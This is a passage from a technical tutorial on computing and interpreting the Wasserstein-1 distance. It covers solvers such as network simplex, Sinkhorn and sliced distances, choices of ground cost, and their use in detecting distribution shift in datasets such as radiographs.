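The theorem provides a way to check any computed distance. The cost of any coupling is an upper bound on W1, and the difference between the two distributions in the expectation of any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 is a lower bound. If the two numbers agree, both equal W1. A reader can check the coupling's row and column sums and the function's Lipschitz inequality without trusting the software that found the coupling and the function.

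In the three-point example, the independent coupling costs 1.50, so W1 is at most 1.50. The horizontal coordinate, with values 0, 1 and 1 at A, B and C, has expectation 0.5 under P and 0.8 under Q, so W1 is at least 0.30. The coordinate sum has values 0, 1 and 3, which differ by exactly the l1 distances between the points, so it has Lipschitz constant 1. Its expectations are 0.9 under P and 1.8 under Q. The difference of 0.90 equals the cost of the direct coupling, so W1 = 0.90.

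We can often construct such a function from a proposed plan, because h must change by the full distance along every move in an optimal plan. The direct coupling moves probability from A to C, so let h be 0 at A and 3 at C. B is 1 away from A and 2 away from C, so h must be 1 at B. *A combinatorial Approach to α-Ricci and Lin-Lu-Yau Ricci curvatures on Graphs* (2026) proves that, for graph distances in general, a plan is optimal if the values assigned in this way satisfy the Lipschitz inequality at all points with an excess or a shortage. Monge's map, which has a transport cost of 2.10, fails this test because it moves probability both from A to C and from C to A, so h would have to both rise and fall by 3 from A to C.

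For a function with any Lipschitz constant L > 0, the change in its expectation divided by L is a lower bound on W1. In the blur example, the model's loss has constant 0.4 and its expectation rises by 0.11, so W1 is at least 0.275 grades. Using the grade itself as the function gives the true value, 0.5. The same inequality limits the rise in expected loss to L times W1. It applies to two known distributions, whereas the worst-case risk over a ball has a different dual because Q is also unknown.

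### The one-dimensional formula

On a line, no search is necessary. Let F_P(x) be the probability that P gives to values up to x, known as its cumulative distribution function. Then

W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx,

the area between the two cumulative curves. The difference F_P(x) − F_Q(x) is the net probability that has to cross the point x, and adding up the crossings over the whole line gives the total movement.

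For two samples of equal size on the real line, sorting both and matching them in order minimizes the total distance moved. This is because, if x < x′ and y < y′, the total distance from sending x to y and x′ to y′ is no greater than from sending x to y′ and x′ to y.

Suppose five old images have average brightness 7, 1, 10, 4 and 3, and five new ones have 15, 3, 6, 2 and 5. Matching them in the order listed gives an average distance of 3.6. Matching them in sorted order pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 3, 4 with 5, 7 with 6, and 10 with 15. The distances are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 5, so W1 = 8/5 = 1.6. The area formula gives the same result, because the cumulative distribution curves differ by 0.2 between 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and 10 and 15. These intervals have a total length of 8, so the area is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

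The averages of the two samples, 5 and 6.2, differ by only 1.2, because one image became darker while the others stayed the same or became brighter. A function that attains 1.6 has to decrease where probability moves to lower values. One such function rises with slope 1 up to 6, falls with slope 1 from 6 to 7, and rises with slope 1 after that. Its average is 4.2 on the old values and 5.8 on the new ones, a difference of 1.6.

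### Methods for more than one dimension

Points in higher dimensions have no natural order to sort by, and the best method depends on the number of points and whether the user needs a proof. The table compares the main options for two samples of n points each. "Exact" and "bound" refer to the distance between the two samples and do not account for sampling error.

| Method | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
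| Sorting (one dimension only) | About n log n | Exact |
| Network simplex | Fast in practice, exponential in the worst case | Exact, with a proof |
| Minimum-cost flow with a worst-case guarantee | About n³ log n | Exact, with a proof |
| Flow between neighbouring cells (l1 cost on a grid) | About 2N links for N cells in the plane, instead of N² pairs | Exact for the gridded data |
| Greedy matching of nearest pairs | About n² log n | Upper bound, sometimes very poor |
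| Sinkhorn's algorithm | n² per round | Upper bound if the row and column sums are right, otherwise neither |
| Sliced distances | About n log n per direction | Lower bound |
| Neural-network dual | Depends on training | Lower bound after division by a proved Lipschitz constant, otherwise neither |

Greedy matching pairs the closest old and new points, removes them and repeats. Suppose the old values are 0 and 1.9 and the new ones are 1 and 2.9. Greedy matching pairs 1.9 with 1, which leaves 0 paired with 2.9, and the average distance is 1.9. Pairing the values in sorted order gives an average distance of 1.

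### Exact solvers

*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that transport problems were a large part of George Dantzig's early motivation for linear programming, and that they are equivalent to minimum-cost flow problems, in which goods travel through a network from suppliers to customers. According to Peyré, a naive general-purpose interior-point solver can need on the order of n⁶ operations for a single step. The network simplex method instead takes advantage of the network structure. It keeps a table with at most n + m − 1 positive entries, together with prices that match the distances on those entries, and improves the table one loop at a time.

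Monge's map in the three-point example can serve as a starting table. It moves 0.5 from A to C and 0.2 from C to A, and leaves 0.3 at B. Prices that fit these moves are f = (3, 2, 0) for collection and g = (3, −2, 0) for delivery at A, B and C. The two prices at A add up to 6, but leaving probability at A should cost nothing. Leaving one unit at A and one at C, instead of exchanging them, therefore saves 6. Only 0.2 goes from C to A, so the method can make this change for 0.2 of the probability, which saves 1.2 and lowers the cost from 2.10 to 0.90. After the update, f is unchanged and g is (−3, −2, 0). These prices satisfy all nine constraints, so the method stops. Up to sign and a constant, f is the function with values 0, 1 and 3, so the solver's prices also prove that 0.90 is the minimum cost.

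*An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) describes this stopping test and notes that POT, a widely used Python library, implements a variant of the network simplex. The number of steps can grow exponentially on adversarial inputs, but Peyré rates the method among the most effective exact solvers for medium-sized problems. Because software rounds numbers, a careful user recomputes both bounds from the returned table and prices.

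### Ling and Okada's reduction for l1 cost on a grid

The l1 distance between two cells of a regular grid is the length of a shortest path that moves only between neighbouring cells, so any long move can be replaced by a chain of short ones of the same total length. *EMD-L1* (Ling and Okada, 2006) uses this to reduce the number of unknowns from order N² to order N for a histogram with N cells. The unknowns are the flows between neighbours, and outflow minus inflow at each cell must equal P minus Q there. In the three-point example, 0.3 flows from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1) and then to (1, 2), crossing three links of length 1 for a total cost of 0.90.

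For a 320-by-320 grid, the full table has about 10.5 billion entries, while the neighbour network has 204,160 links. The dual shrinks in the same way, because a function that changes by at most 1 across each link has Lipschitz constant at most 1 over the whole grid.

The shortcut is exact because the cost is l1. If the cost is Euclidean, a path along the grid can be up to 41% longer than the straight-line distance. A bound in *On the Computation of Kantorovich-Wasserstein Distances between 2D-Histograms* (2018) implies that adding diagonal links reduces this maximum error to about 8%.

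The method compares two distributions over the cells of a grid, such as two joint histograms of patient age and image brightness. It can also compare two single images if brightness is treated as probability. It can't compare two collections of 320-by-320 radiographs, because each image is a point in a space with 102,400 coordinates and a grid over that space would need far too many cells. Even five features with 50 bins each produce more than 300 million cells. Binning also introduces an error, because rounding every point to the centre of its bin can change W1 by up to kw when each of k features has bins of width w.

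More recent work uses graphics processors to solve such problems faster. The grid solver in *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas-Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) handles any cost that is a sum of separate costs along each axis, including l1. On a square grid of N points, each iteration takes on the order of N^1.5 operations instead of N², which is about 320 times fewer on a 320-by-320 grid. Memory use grows in proportion to N.

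### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Sinkhorn's algorithm solves a slightly different problem that is easier to compute. It minimizes the transport cost minus τ times the entropy of the table, −Σ π log π, which is larger the more evenly the table spreads its probability. (Most of the literature writes ε for τ.) The minimizer has the form u(x) K(x, y) v(y), where K(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)/τ), and the algorithm finds the factors u and v as follows:

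1. Compute K and set every v(y) to 1.
2. Set u(x) = P(x) / Σ_y K(x, y) v(y), which makes every row sum correct.
3. Set v(y) = Q(y) / Σ_x u(x) K(x, y), which makes every column sum correct but disturbs the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of sums are close enough.

With τ = 1, the three-point example has K = 0.368 between A and B, 0.135 between B and C, and 0.050 between A and C. After one round the table is:

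| From \ to | A | B | C | Row sum | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.162 | 0.111 | 0.041 | 0.314 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.034 | 0.170 | 0.063 | 0.267 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.419 | 0.2 |

The table's transport cost is 0.44, less than half the true distance, which is possible because the table isn't a coupling of P and Q. A simple repair is to shrink row C to its required total, then distribute the missing probability among the points that still have too little leaving or arriving. The repaired table is a coupling with a transport cost of 1.02, which is an upper bound on W1. The factors also give a lower bound. Using τ log v(y) as the delivery price g(y) in the formula for h produces a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1, whose expectations under P and Q differ by 0.49. With these two calculations, one round is enough to prove that W1 lies between 0.49 and 1.02.

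At convergence, the same two bounds are 0.87 and 0.96. The upper bound stays above 0.90 however long the algorithm runs, because the entropy term rewards unnecessary movement. Software may return the whole penalized objective instead of the transport cost. In this example the objective is −0.91, which is a valid lower bound but useless. In a second common version, which measures entropy relative to the independent coupling, the objective is 1.15. Peyré shows that both versions have the same optimal table, so the user must check which number the program prints.

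A smaller τ reduces the bias but slows convergence. At τ = 0.1 the converged cost agrees with 0.90 to eight decimal places. Peyré's bound on the number of rounds needed for a final error of δ grows like 1/δ², apart from logarithmic factors and the range of the costs. Large distances can also cause numerical errors. If two images are 102,400 apart and τ = 1, a computer rounds exp(−102,400) to zero, and the divisions can fail. Working with logarithms avoids this, as does choosing τ in proportion to typical distances.

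The method is appealing because each round is only a pair of matrix–vector products, which graphics processors compute very quickly. *cuRegOT* (2026) presents a solver that replaces these rounds with Newton-type steps on sparse matrices and reuses the pattern of nonzero entries from one step to the next. This solves the entropic problem faster but does not remove the bias due to τ.

### How fast an approximation can be

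Both the network simplex and Sinkhorn's algorithm normally read all n² distances. *Tight Pair Query Lower Bounds for Matching and Earth Mover's Distance* (2025) proves that if the distances have no known structure, any algorithm that achieves a sufficiently small additive error must read almost n² of them.

*Approximating High-Dimensional Earth Mover's Distance as Fast as Closest Pair* (Beretta, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that exploits the structure of points with coordinates. For l1 and Euclidean distances, its running time grows more slowly than n² at any fixed relative error δ. The algorithm works on the dual, which has only 2n unknowns but n² constraints, so even checking a solution directly takes n² tests. It puts more weight on the constraints that the current prices violate, and uses a fast search for close pairs to sample from these weights without storing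 them. The exponent of n is 2 minus a term of order δ^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, compared with a term of order δ² for the previous best algorithm. At δ = 0.1, δ^(1/3) is 0.46 and δ² is 0.01, but the theorems don't specify the constants that multiply them. The gain vanishes as δ goes to zero, so the algorithm doesn't replace exact solvers.

Coarser estimates need even less data. *Range Counting Oracles for Geometric Problems* (2025) estimates the distance using only counts of how many points of each sample lie in chosen boxes. For points on an integer grid with side Δ, the relative error is of order log Δ, with an additive error that shrinks as the number of counts grows. That might be enough to detect a large shift in a big database, but not to support a certificate.

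### Sliced distances

Sliced distances reduce the problem to sorting. The user picks a random direction θ, replaces each point x by the single number θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, and computes W1 between the resulting one-dimensional samples by sorting them. The user repeats this for many directions and averages the results. Applying a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 to all the data can't increase W1, so each slice gives a lower bound on the original W1 if the function θ · x meets that condition. For l1 cost, it does when no coordinate of θ exceeds 1 in absolute value, which is true of the usual random directions because they have Euclidean length 1.

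They can also greatly underestimate the distance. In the three-point example, the average over all directions of Euclidean length 1 is 0.43, and the maximum is 0.67. The direction (1, 1), which has length √2, gives the full 0.90. The gap is much larger in high dimensions. If every pixel of a 320-by-320 radiograph becomes one unit brighter, W1 is 102,400, but the average slice is about 0.8. The direction with every coordinate equal to 1 again gives the exact distance.

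The sum of the coordinatewise distances is another lower bound that needs only sorting. It is exact for the brightening but zero when the text marker moves from the edema cases to the others. The slice in direction (1, 1) gives the true distance of 1 for that change. Both bounds are quick to compute, so a user can calculate both and keep the larger.

### Neural-network estimates

A neural network can also serve as h. Training adjusts the network to maximize E_P h − E_Q h while trying to keep its Lipschitz constant at 1. The method became popular through Wasserstein GANs, image generators that learn by reducing this difference between generated and real images.

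The result is a lower bound only if the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Many implementations just penalize steep gradients at sampled points, so the network can be steeper elsewhere. For example, if a network outputs 0, 1.2 and 3.6 at A, B and C, the difference in expectation is 1.08, which is more than the true distance. If training stops early, the estimate can also be far too low. Without further checks, the estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

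W1 with l1 cost requires a limit on the network's largest partial derivative. The usual penalty instead limits the Euclidean length of the gradient, which corresponds to W1 with Euclidean cost. For the uniformly brighter radiographs, W1 is 320 with Euclidean cost and 102,400 with l1 cost.

Dividing the estimate by a proved upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant gives a valid lower bound on the distance. Dividing 1.08 by the network's actual constant of 1.2 gives 0.90. For a large network, the actual constant is hard to compute, and the standard substitute, the product of the layers' constants, can be far too large. If that product were 12, the proved lower bound would be 0.09.

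## Choosing the ground cost and comparing W1 with other measures of shift

To compute W1, the user must first choose a ground cost, which determines which changes count as large. The ground cost also distinguishes W1 from total variation and the KL divergence, which ignore how far apart the outcomes are.

### An arithmetic test without overlap

Wang, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, trained a transformer to read four numbers and output their average and the square of that average. Each training number lay between 0 and 10 and had a fractional part below 0.5, such as 3.2 or 7.4. In each of six test sets, numbered i = 0 to 5, the numbers lay between i and i + 10 and had fractional parts of at least 0.5, so no test input could have appeared in training.

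The total variation between the training distribution and each of these six test distributions is 1, its maximum, because the event "all fractional parts are below 0.5" has probability 1 in training and 0 in testing. The KL divergence is infinite for all six. Both measures therefore give the same value whether a test distribution is half a unit away or much farther.

W1 can measure how far each test set is from the training data. Adding i + 0.5 to each of the four numbers in a training input gives a possible input for test set i. The l1 cost of this shift is 4i + 2, which Wang and colleagues use as an upper bound on W1. The bound is exact if the numbers are independent and uniform over their allowed values. In that case, the shifted training inputs have exactly the test distribution, so the shift is a valid coupling. No coupling can have a lower cost, because the sum of the four numbers has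 Lipschitz constant 1 in the l1 norm and its expectation rises by 4i + 2.

| Test set i | Total variation | Total variation with bins of width 1 | W1 with l1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.76 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 18 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.94 | 22 |

The third column shows the usual remedy for total variation, sorting the numbers into bins first. This works only if the bins suit the shift. Bins of width 1 completely hide the change in test set 0, while bins of width 0.5 give a total variation of 1 for all six sets.

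The model's mean squared error on the final answer rose with i. Wang and colleagues plot it on a logarithmic scale without stating the values. Some of the rise would have happened anyway, because the correct answers also grow. A model whose answers were always 10% too high would have a mean squared error about 11 times as large on test set 5 as on test set 0. The share of test inputs with at least one number above the training range also grows, from 0 to 94%. The results therefore fit W1, but they would fit any measure that increases with i. The paper also has a theorem that bounds the error in terms of W1, but its proof depends on a lemma that fails even for f(x) = x, so the measurements are the only evidence here.

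The same lack of overlap occurs outside arithmetic. Two collections of radiographs almost never contain the same image, so the total variation between the raw samples is 1 even if both come from the same hospital. *DC4L* (2023), which trains a controller to undo corruption in images, uses a Wasserstein distance partly because a measure that stays at its maximum can't be used to reward the controller for a partial repair.

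### Total variation and Lévy–Prokhorov as transport costs

Total variation is a transport distance whose ground cost is 0 for probability that stays put and 1 for probability that moves, however far. The cost of a coupling is then the share of probability that moves, and the smallest possible share is the total variation. In the three-point example, 0.3 has to leave A, so the total variation is 0.3, compared with a transport cost of 0.9 under the l1 ground cost.

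Under the 0/1 cost, a function has Lipschitz constant at most 1 if its largest and smallest values differ by at most 1. A loss that counts errors meets this condition, so an error rate can't change by more than the total variation. The bound doesn't require the loss to be smooth. For the arithmetic test sets, though, it is uninformative, because it allows the error rate to rise by up to 100 percentage points.

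Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a cost between the two. The cost per unit of probability is 0 for moves up to a distance ε and 1 for longer moves. The minimum total cost, LP_ε, is the share of probability that has to move farther than ε. In the three-point example, LP_ε is 0.3 for every ε below 2 and drops to zero at ε = 2, which is the value of W∞.

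A Lévy–Prokhorov ball contains every Q with LP_ε(P, Q) ≤ ρ. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that these are exactly the distributions reachable from P by first moving all the probability by at most ε and then changing a share ρ of it arbitrarily.

W1 can be the same for a large change in a few cases and a small change in many. Suppose that all cases start at the same point on a line. If 1% of them move by 10, W1 is 0.1, and it is also 0.1 if all of them move by 0.1.

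| Measure | 1% of cases move by 10 | All cases move by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| W2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| W∞ | 10 | 0.1 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.01 | Infinite |
| LP_ε with ε = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

Both shifts have the same W1, but the first can raise a classifier's error rate by at most 1 percentage point, while the second can make it wrong on every case if all the cases started within 0.1 of the decision threshold.

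One reply is that W1 is enough for a guarantee on average loss. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, its expectation can rise by at most 0.1 × L in either case. This doesn't help with error counts, which have no finite Lipschitz constant on a line. For those, a user can report the transport cost along with the share of the probability that the coupling moves farther than, say, 0.1, 1 and 10. W1 also limits these shares. A coupling with average distance r can move at most a share r/ε farther than ε, so LP_ε ≤ W1/ε. With W1 = 0.1, some coupling moves no more than 10% of the probability farther than 1.

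### l1, l2 or maximum norm

For the arithmetic test sets, W1 is 4i + 2 with the l1 norm, 2i + 1 with the l2 norm and i + 0.5 with the maximum norm. A function's Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm, so the smaller distance under the maximum norm does not make the shift less serious. The average of the four numbers has Lipschitz constant 1/4 in the l1 norm, 1/2 in the l2 norm and 1 in the maximum norm. Multiplying each constant by its distance gives i + 0.5, which is exactly how much the average rises.

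The norms give different bounds when the function depends on only some of the coordinates, or when only some of them shift:

| Function | Shift | True change | l1 bound | l2 bound | Maximum-norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four numbers | All four rise by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First number only | All four rise by 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of four numbers | Only the first rises by 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

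The l1 norm suits large changes in a few coordinates, such as a text marker in the corner of a radiograph or one broken sensor, when the model depends a little on each of many coordinates. The maximum norm suits small changes to every coordinate, when the model depends on only a few of them. The l2 norm lies in between, and rotating the axes doesn't change it. This is useful for the internal representations of a neural network, whose individual coordinates often have no clear meaning.

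### Units and feature scaling

W1 has the units of the ground cost, so its value means little on its own. *Generative Models for Modeling and Synthesizing MIMO Channels in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), which generates artificial radio signals, notes that the absolute size of a Wasserstein distance is hard to interpret and instead tracks how the distance changes during training. A hospital could do something similar by comparing this month's distance with the distance that a known, harmless scanner update caused.

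Features with different units need weights. Suppose every patient at a new hospital is 14 years older than at the old one, and every image is 0.2 brighter on a scale from 0 to 1. The l1 cost gives W1 = 14.2, almost all of it from age. With age in decades, W1 is 1.6. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation under P, say 17 years for age and 0.1 for brightness, gives W1 = 0.82 + 2 = 2.82. Most of the distance then comes from brightness.

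Standardizing is a reasonable default, but it gives a very large weight to a feature that hardly varies under P, and a feature that appears twice in the data counts twice under l1. The standard deviations should stay fixed at their values under P, since recomputing them each month would make the monthly distances incomparable.

If the purpose is to limit a loss, the weights can come from the loss. Suppose the loss changes by at most 0.01 per year of age and 0.5 per unit of brightness. With these numbers as weights, the loss has Lipschitz constant 1 and W1 is 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24, so the expected loss can rise by at most 0.24.

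### Including labels in the cost

To register a pure change in the labelling rule, which input distances miss, the ground cost can include the labels if they are available for both distributions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, use the form

d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + c |y − y′|.

The constant c is the cost of changing a label by one unit, measured in units of input distance. In the earlier example, a text marker appears on exactly the edema cases under P and on exactly the other cases under Q. One can turn P into Q by changing the marker on every image, at a cost of 1, or by changing every label, at a cost of c, so W1 is the smaller of 1 and c. W1 is therefore 0 when c = 0 and only 0.1 when c = 0.1, although a model that relied on the marker would go from always right to always wrong.

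We can again use the loss to choose c, the cost of switching the label. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of input distance, and by at most J when only the label switches between 0 and 1, then c = J/L gives the loss a Lipschitz constant of at most L over inputs and labels together. In the blur example, L is 0.4, so J = 1 would give c = 2.5 grades.

Letting c grow without limit gives the label-preserving cost, under which only inputs can move. J then no longer matters, and a proof only has to control how the loss changes with the input. If each label has the same probability under P as under Q, the distance is the average of the W1 distances for each label, weighted by the label's probability.

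Under the label-preserving cost, the distance is infinite if the label frequencies differ at all. Edema was more common at Stanford than at NIH, so no ball of finite radius around the NIH distribution contains the Stanford one. One has to compare Stanford's edema cases with NIH's, do the same for the other cases, and handle the change in frequency separately. The labelling rule can also change while the distance stays finite. In the marker example the distance is 1, although the probability of edema given a marker falls from 1 to 0.

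### Distance between transformations

Pixel distances are a poor description of some physical changes. A new stain or scanner may change the colours of a whole image, which is a large movement in the l1 norm even when a pathologist would barely notice it. An alternative is to measure the size of the transformation. Suppose that a colour change multiplies the red, green and blue values by exp(a), exp(b) and exp(c). The distance between an image and its recoloured version can then be |a| + |b| + |c|, with an infinite distance between images that no such change connects. If a scanner makes red 10% stronger and blue 5% weaker, every image moves by |log 1.10| + |log 0.95| = 0.147, whatever its size or content. (A completely black channel looks the same under any multiplier, so the distance should use the smallest change that works.)

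This is a metric because applying one change after another adds their parameters, and negating a change's parameters undoes it. Real image formats complicate this because they cut off colour values at the maximum, and no later change can recover the original value.

The infinite distances also limit which shifts such a ball can describe. Because no colour change turns one patient's tissue into another's, the ball contains the distributions that a changed scanner could produce from the same tissue samples, but not the distribution from a hospital with different patients.

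### Costs learned from observed movements

Sometimes a few individual movements are known even though most of the data are not linked. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, use such movements to make similar ones cheaper. Their method writes each known displacement as a vector v, adds up the matrices vvᵀ to get a matrix Σ, and replaces the Euclidean distance with

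d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ (I + ηΣ)⁻¹ (x − y)],

where I is the identity matrix and η sets how strongly the known movements count. Suppose that one tracked bird flew 3 units south, and η = 1. Distances along the north–south line then shrink by a factor of √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16, and distances along the east–west line stay the same. Flying 3 units south now costs 0.95, less than flying 1 unit east.

Naumann and colleagues tested the method on data where the true pairs were known by measuring the distance between the predicted and true destinations. For household energy readings one hour apart, five known pairs reduced the average error from 0.25 to 0.06. For readings six hours apart, it fell from 1.82 to 1.26. Shuffling the known pairs raised the six-hour error to 1.98, so the benefit came from the correct pairs. The method also recovered a plausible southward migration for 2,266 bird positions using the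 tracks of only four birds. Its plausibility was judged by eye on a map because the other birds' true routes were unknown.

These experiments minimize squared distances, as W2 does, but the formula defines a norm, so W1 can use it too. The learned cost helps explain a past shift, but it doesn't by itself make a guarantee stronger. It shortens distances in the directions of that shift, and Lipschitz constants grow there to match. In the bird example, a function that changes by 1 per unit of latitude has Lipschitz constant 1 under the Euclidean distance and 3.16 under the learned one. A ball of fixed radius also extends farther in the directions of the past shift, and there may be no reason to expect the next shift to follow them.

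### Harmless changes

W1 counts all movement of probability mass, whether or not it affects the model. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, found shifts in income and hospital-readmission data that changed the distribution without harming accuracy. It therefore uses the distributional signal only to confirm that a shift has occurred, and adds a second signal to estimate the change in accuracy.

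W1 also measures the size of a shift but not its direction. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues scaled the hidden parameters that generated a model's inputs up or down by the same percentage. Their upper bound on W1 was the same in both cases, but the model's error was higher when the parameters went up. A shift can even improve a model's results, as with the Hanoi radiographs, and W1 would still be positive.

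A user can reduce this problem by choosing a cost that ignores harmless movement. For example, Badea and colleagues' alterations to internal representations would have almost no cost if the ground cost compared the classifiers' outputs. At the extreme, the cost could be the difference in loss between two cases, so only changes in loss would count. But this requires labels for the new data, and someone who has those can compute the average loss directly. A cost tailored to one model is also of little use for assessing how a shift affects another.

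Another option is to measure how much each feature contributes to the distance. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) develops a general method for this. With l1 cost the calculation is simple, because the cost of any coupling is a sum over coordinates. If most of W1 comes from a feature that the model doesn't use, the user can drop that feature from the ground cost or reduce its weight.

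### Whether W1 predicts loss of accuracy

Several studies have tested how well such distances track a model's performance. In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied conformal prediction, which outputs a range of values that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A shift can raise or lower the actual probability, and they call the difference between the actual and chosen probabilities the coverage gap. They ranked test sets by each distance and by average coverage gap, then compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely.

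| Dataset | W1 | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Traffic, PeMSD4 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Traffic, PeMSD8 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Traffic, Seattle | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Epidemics, US states | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Epidemics, Japanese prefectures | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

W1 did better than total variation on five of the six datasets and better than KL on all six. But the design of the comparison favours W1, because Xu and colleagues computed the distances between distributions of prediction errors rather than inputs. In one dimension, W1 is the area between two cumulative curves, and the coverage gap is the vertical distance between the same curves at one point. Averaging the gap over many coverage levels therefore gives something close to W1. Computing prediction errors also requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure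 the coverage gap directly. The study is good evidence for using W1 as a training objective, as Xu and colleagues do, but weaker evidence that W1 can predict failures on unlabelled data.

Their theory also shows how hard it is to handle a changed labelling rule. It bounds W1 between the error distributions by a multiple of W1 between the inputs, plus η times a second distance, which compares the labels the old rule would give the new inputs with the labels those inputs actually have. If the marker is the only input in the marker example, both distances are zero, because half the images have a marker and half the patients have edema both before and after the shift. Yet a model that follows the marker goes from making no errors to getting every image wrong. The bound provides no information in this case because η is infinite.

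Results on inputs and learned features are mixed. In *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026) trained models to compress radio-channel data from one dataset and tested them on others. To compare the datasets, they reduced the data to a few dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and measured Wasserstein and Euclidean distances between the results. These distances had correlations above 0.85 with performance. For a task with labels, they built the labels into the distance and added a penalty for imbalanced datasets.

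A distance can predict a loss of accuracy only if it measures the change in the data that causes the loss. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on images from ten new days at the same lake, taken with the same camera. One classifier's accuracy fell from 92% on the original test set to 77% on the new images. The class frequencies had changed, but Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to changes in how images of the same class looked. A distance between the class frequencies alone would have missed most of the cause.

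The choice of features may matter more than the choice of distance. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) compared six collections of heart ultrasound images. The measure that best predicted the loss of performance depended on whether they applied it to hand-designed image features or to a neural network's internal features. Models did not always do worst on the collections that were easiest to tell apart. Standardizing brightness hardly changed how distinguishable the collections were, while cropping the images to a common field of view improved several of the worst results, so a distance based on brightness would have missed much of what affected performance.

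A hospital that wants to use W1 as a warning should first check, on past shifts with known outcomes, whether larger distances went with larger losses. Even if they did, the relationship may fail when the labelling rule changes. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* cites a benchmark whose creators consider such changes the most critical for performance.

### When another measure fits better

If a shift only changes how common certain cases are, the distance between the cases is irrelevant. Suppose edema rose from 2.2% to 16.8% of radiographs, while the images for each diagnosis kept the same distribution. The total variation would be 0.146, so no classifier's error rate could rise by more than 14.6 percentage points. W1 would be 0.146 times the distance between typical edema images and other images, which could be a huge number in pixel units but would add no information about the errors.

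Total variation, the KL divergence and the squared Hellinger distance belong to a family called f-divergences, which depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities at each point. They also suit models whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, prove a bound for any loss with a known maximum, using only the average and variance of the loss under P. The bound applies to all distributions within a given Hellinger distance,

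H(P, Q) = √[½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²],

which ranges from 0 to 1. For a classifier with a 10% error rate, the bound at H = 0.1 is an error rate of 20%. It needs no access to the inside of the model, and Weber and colleagues apply it to large image classifiers for which a useful Lipschitz constant would be very hard to compute. But H reaches its maximum of 1 whenever P and Q don't overlap, so the method can't certify anything useful for the arithmetic test sets.

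A Lévy–Prokhorov ball fits a shift that changes every case slightly and a few cases drastically, such as a new scanner that also produces some corrupted files. W1 depends on how far each corrupted file moved, whereas ρ depends only on the fraction of files corrupted. Suppose 95% of a model's prediction errors under P are at most 2.6. If each error changes by up to 0.1, 95% are still at most 2.7. If 5% of the cases then change arbitrarily, at least 90% are still at most 2.7. A prediction range of plus or minus 2.7 therefore keeps at least 90% coverage over the whole ball with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, where ε limits the small changes in prediction error. Aolaritei and colleagues use this reasoning for conformal prediction, and show how a ball over inputs and labels translates into one over prediction errors. The user has to choose two numbers instead of one, and both choices require some knowledge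 of the kind of shift to expect.

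## Estimating the distance from samples and setting the radius

Two samples from the same distribution almost never have a W1 of zero, because both would have to contain the same values in the same proportions. In the blur example, the earlier sample of ten radiographs from P had six sharp images, three slightly blurred and one badly blurred. Another sample from P might have four, three and three. The cumulative shares differ by 0.2 at both grade 0 and grade 1, so the two samples are 0.4 grades apart, nearly as far apart as P and Q themselves, whose true distance is 0.5.

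On average, two samples of ten from P are 0.32 grades apart, and two samples of 1,000 are 0.032 apart. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would therefore raise more false alarms in months with fewer images.

The sample distance is also too large on average when P and Q differ. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, it is the largest difference between the two samples' averages of any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. One such function is the best one for the true P and Q, and its expected difference is W1(P, Q). But a different function often separates the particular samples better, so the expected sample distance is at least W1(P, Q) and usually more.

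### The permutation test

A permutation test compares the measured distance with the distances that chance alone would produce:

1. Compute W1 between the old sample and the new one.
2. Pool all the outcomes, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute W1 between the two groups, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are, say, 999 shuffled distances.
4. Count the shuffled distances that are at least as large as the original, add one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

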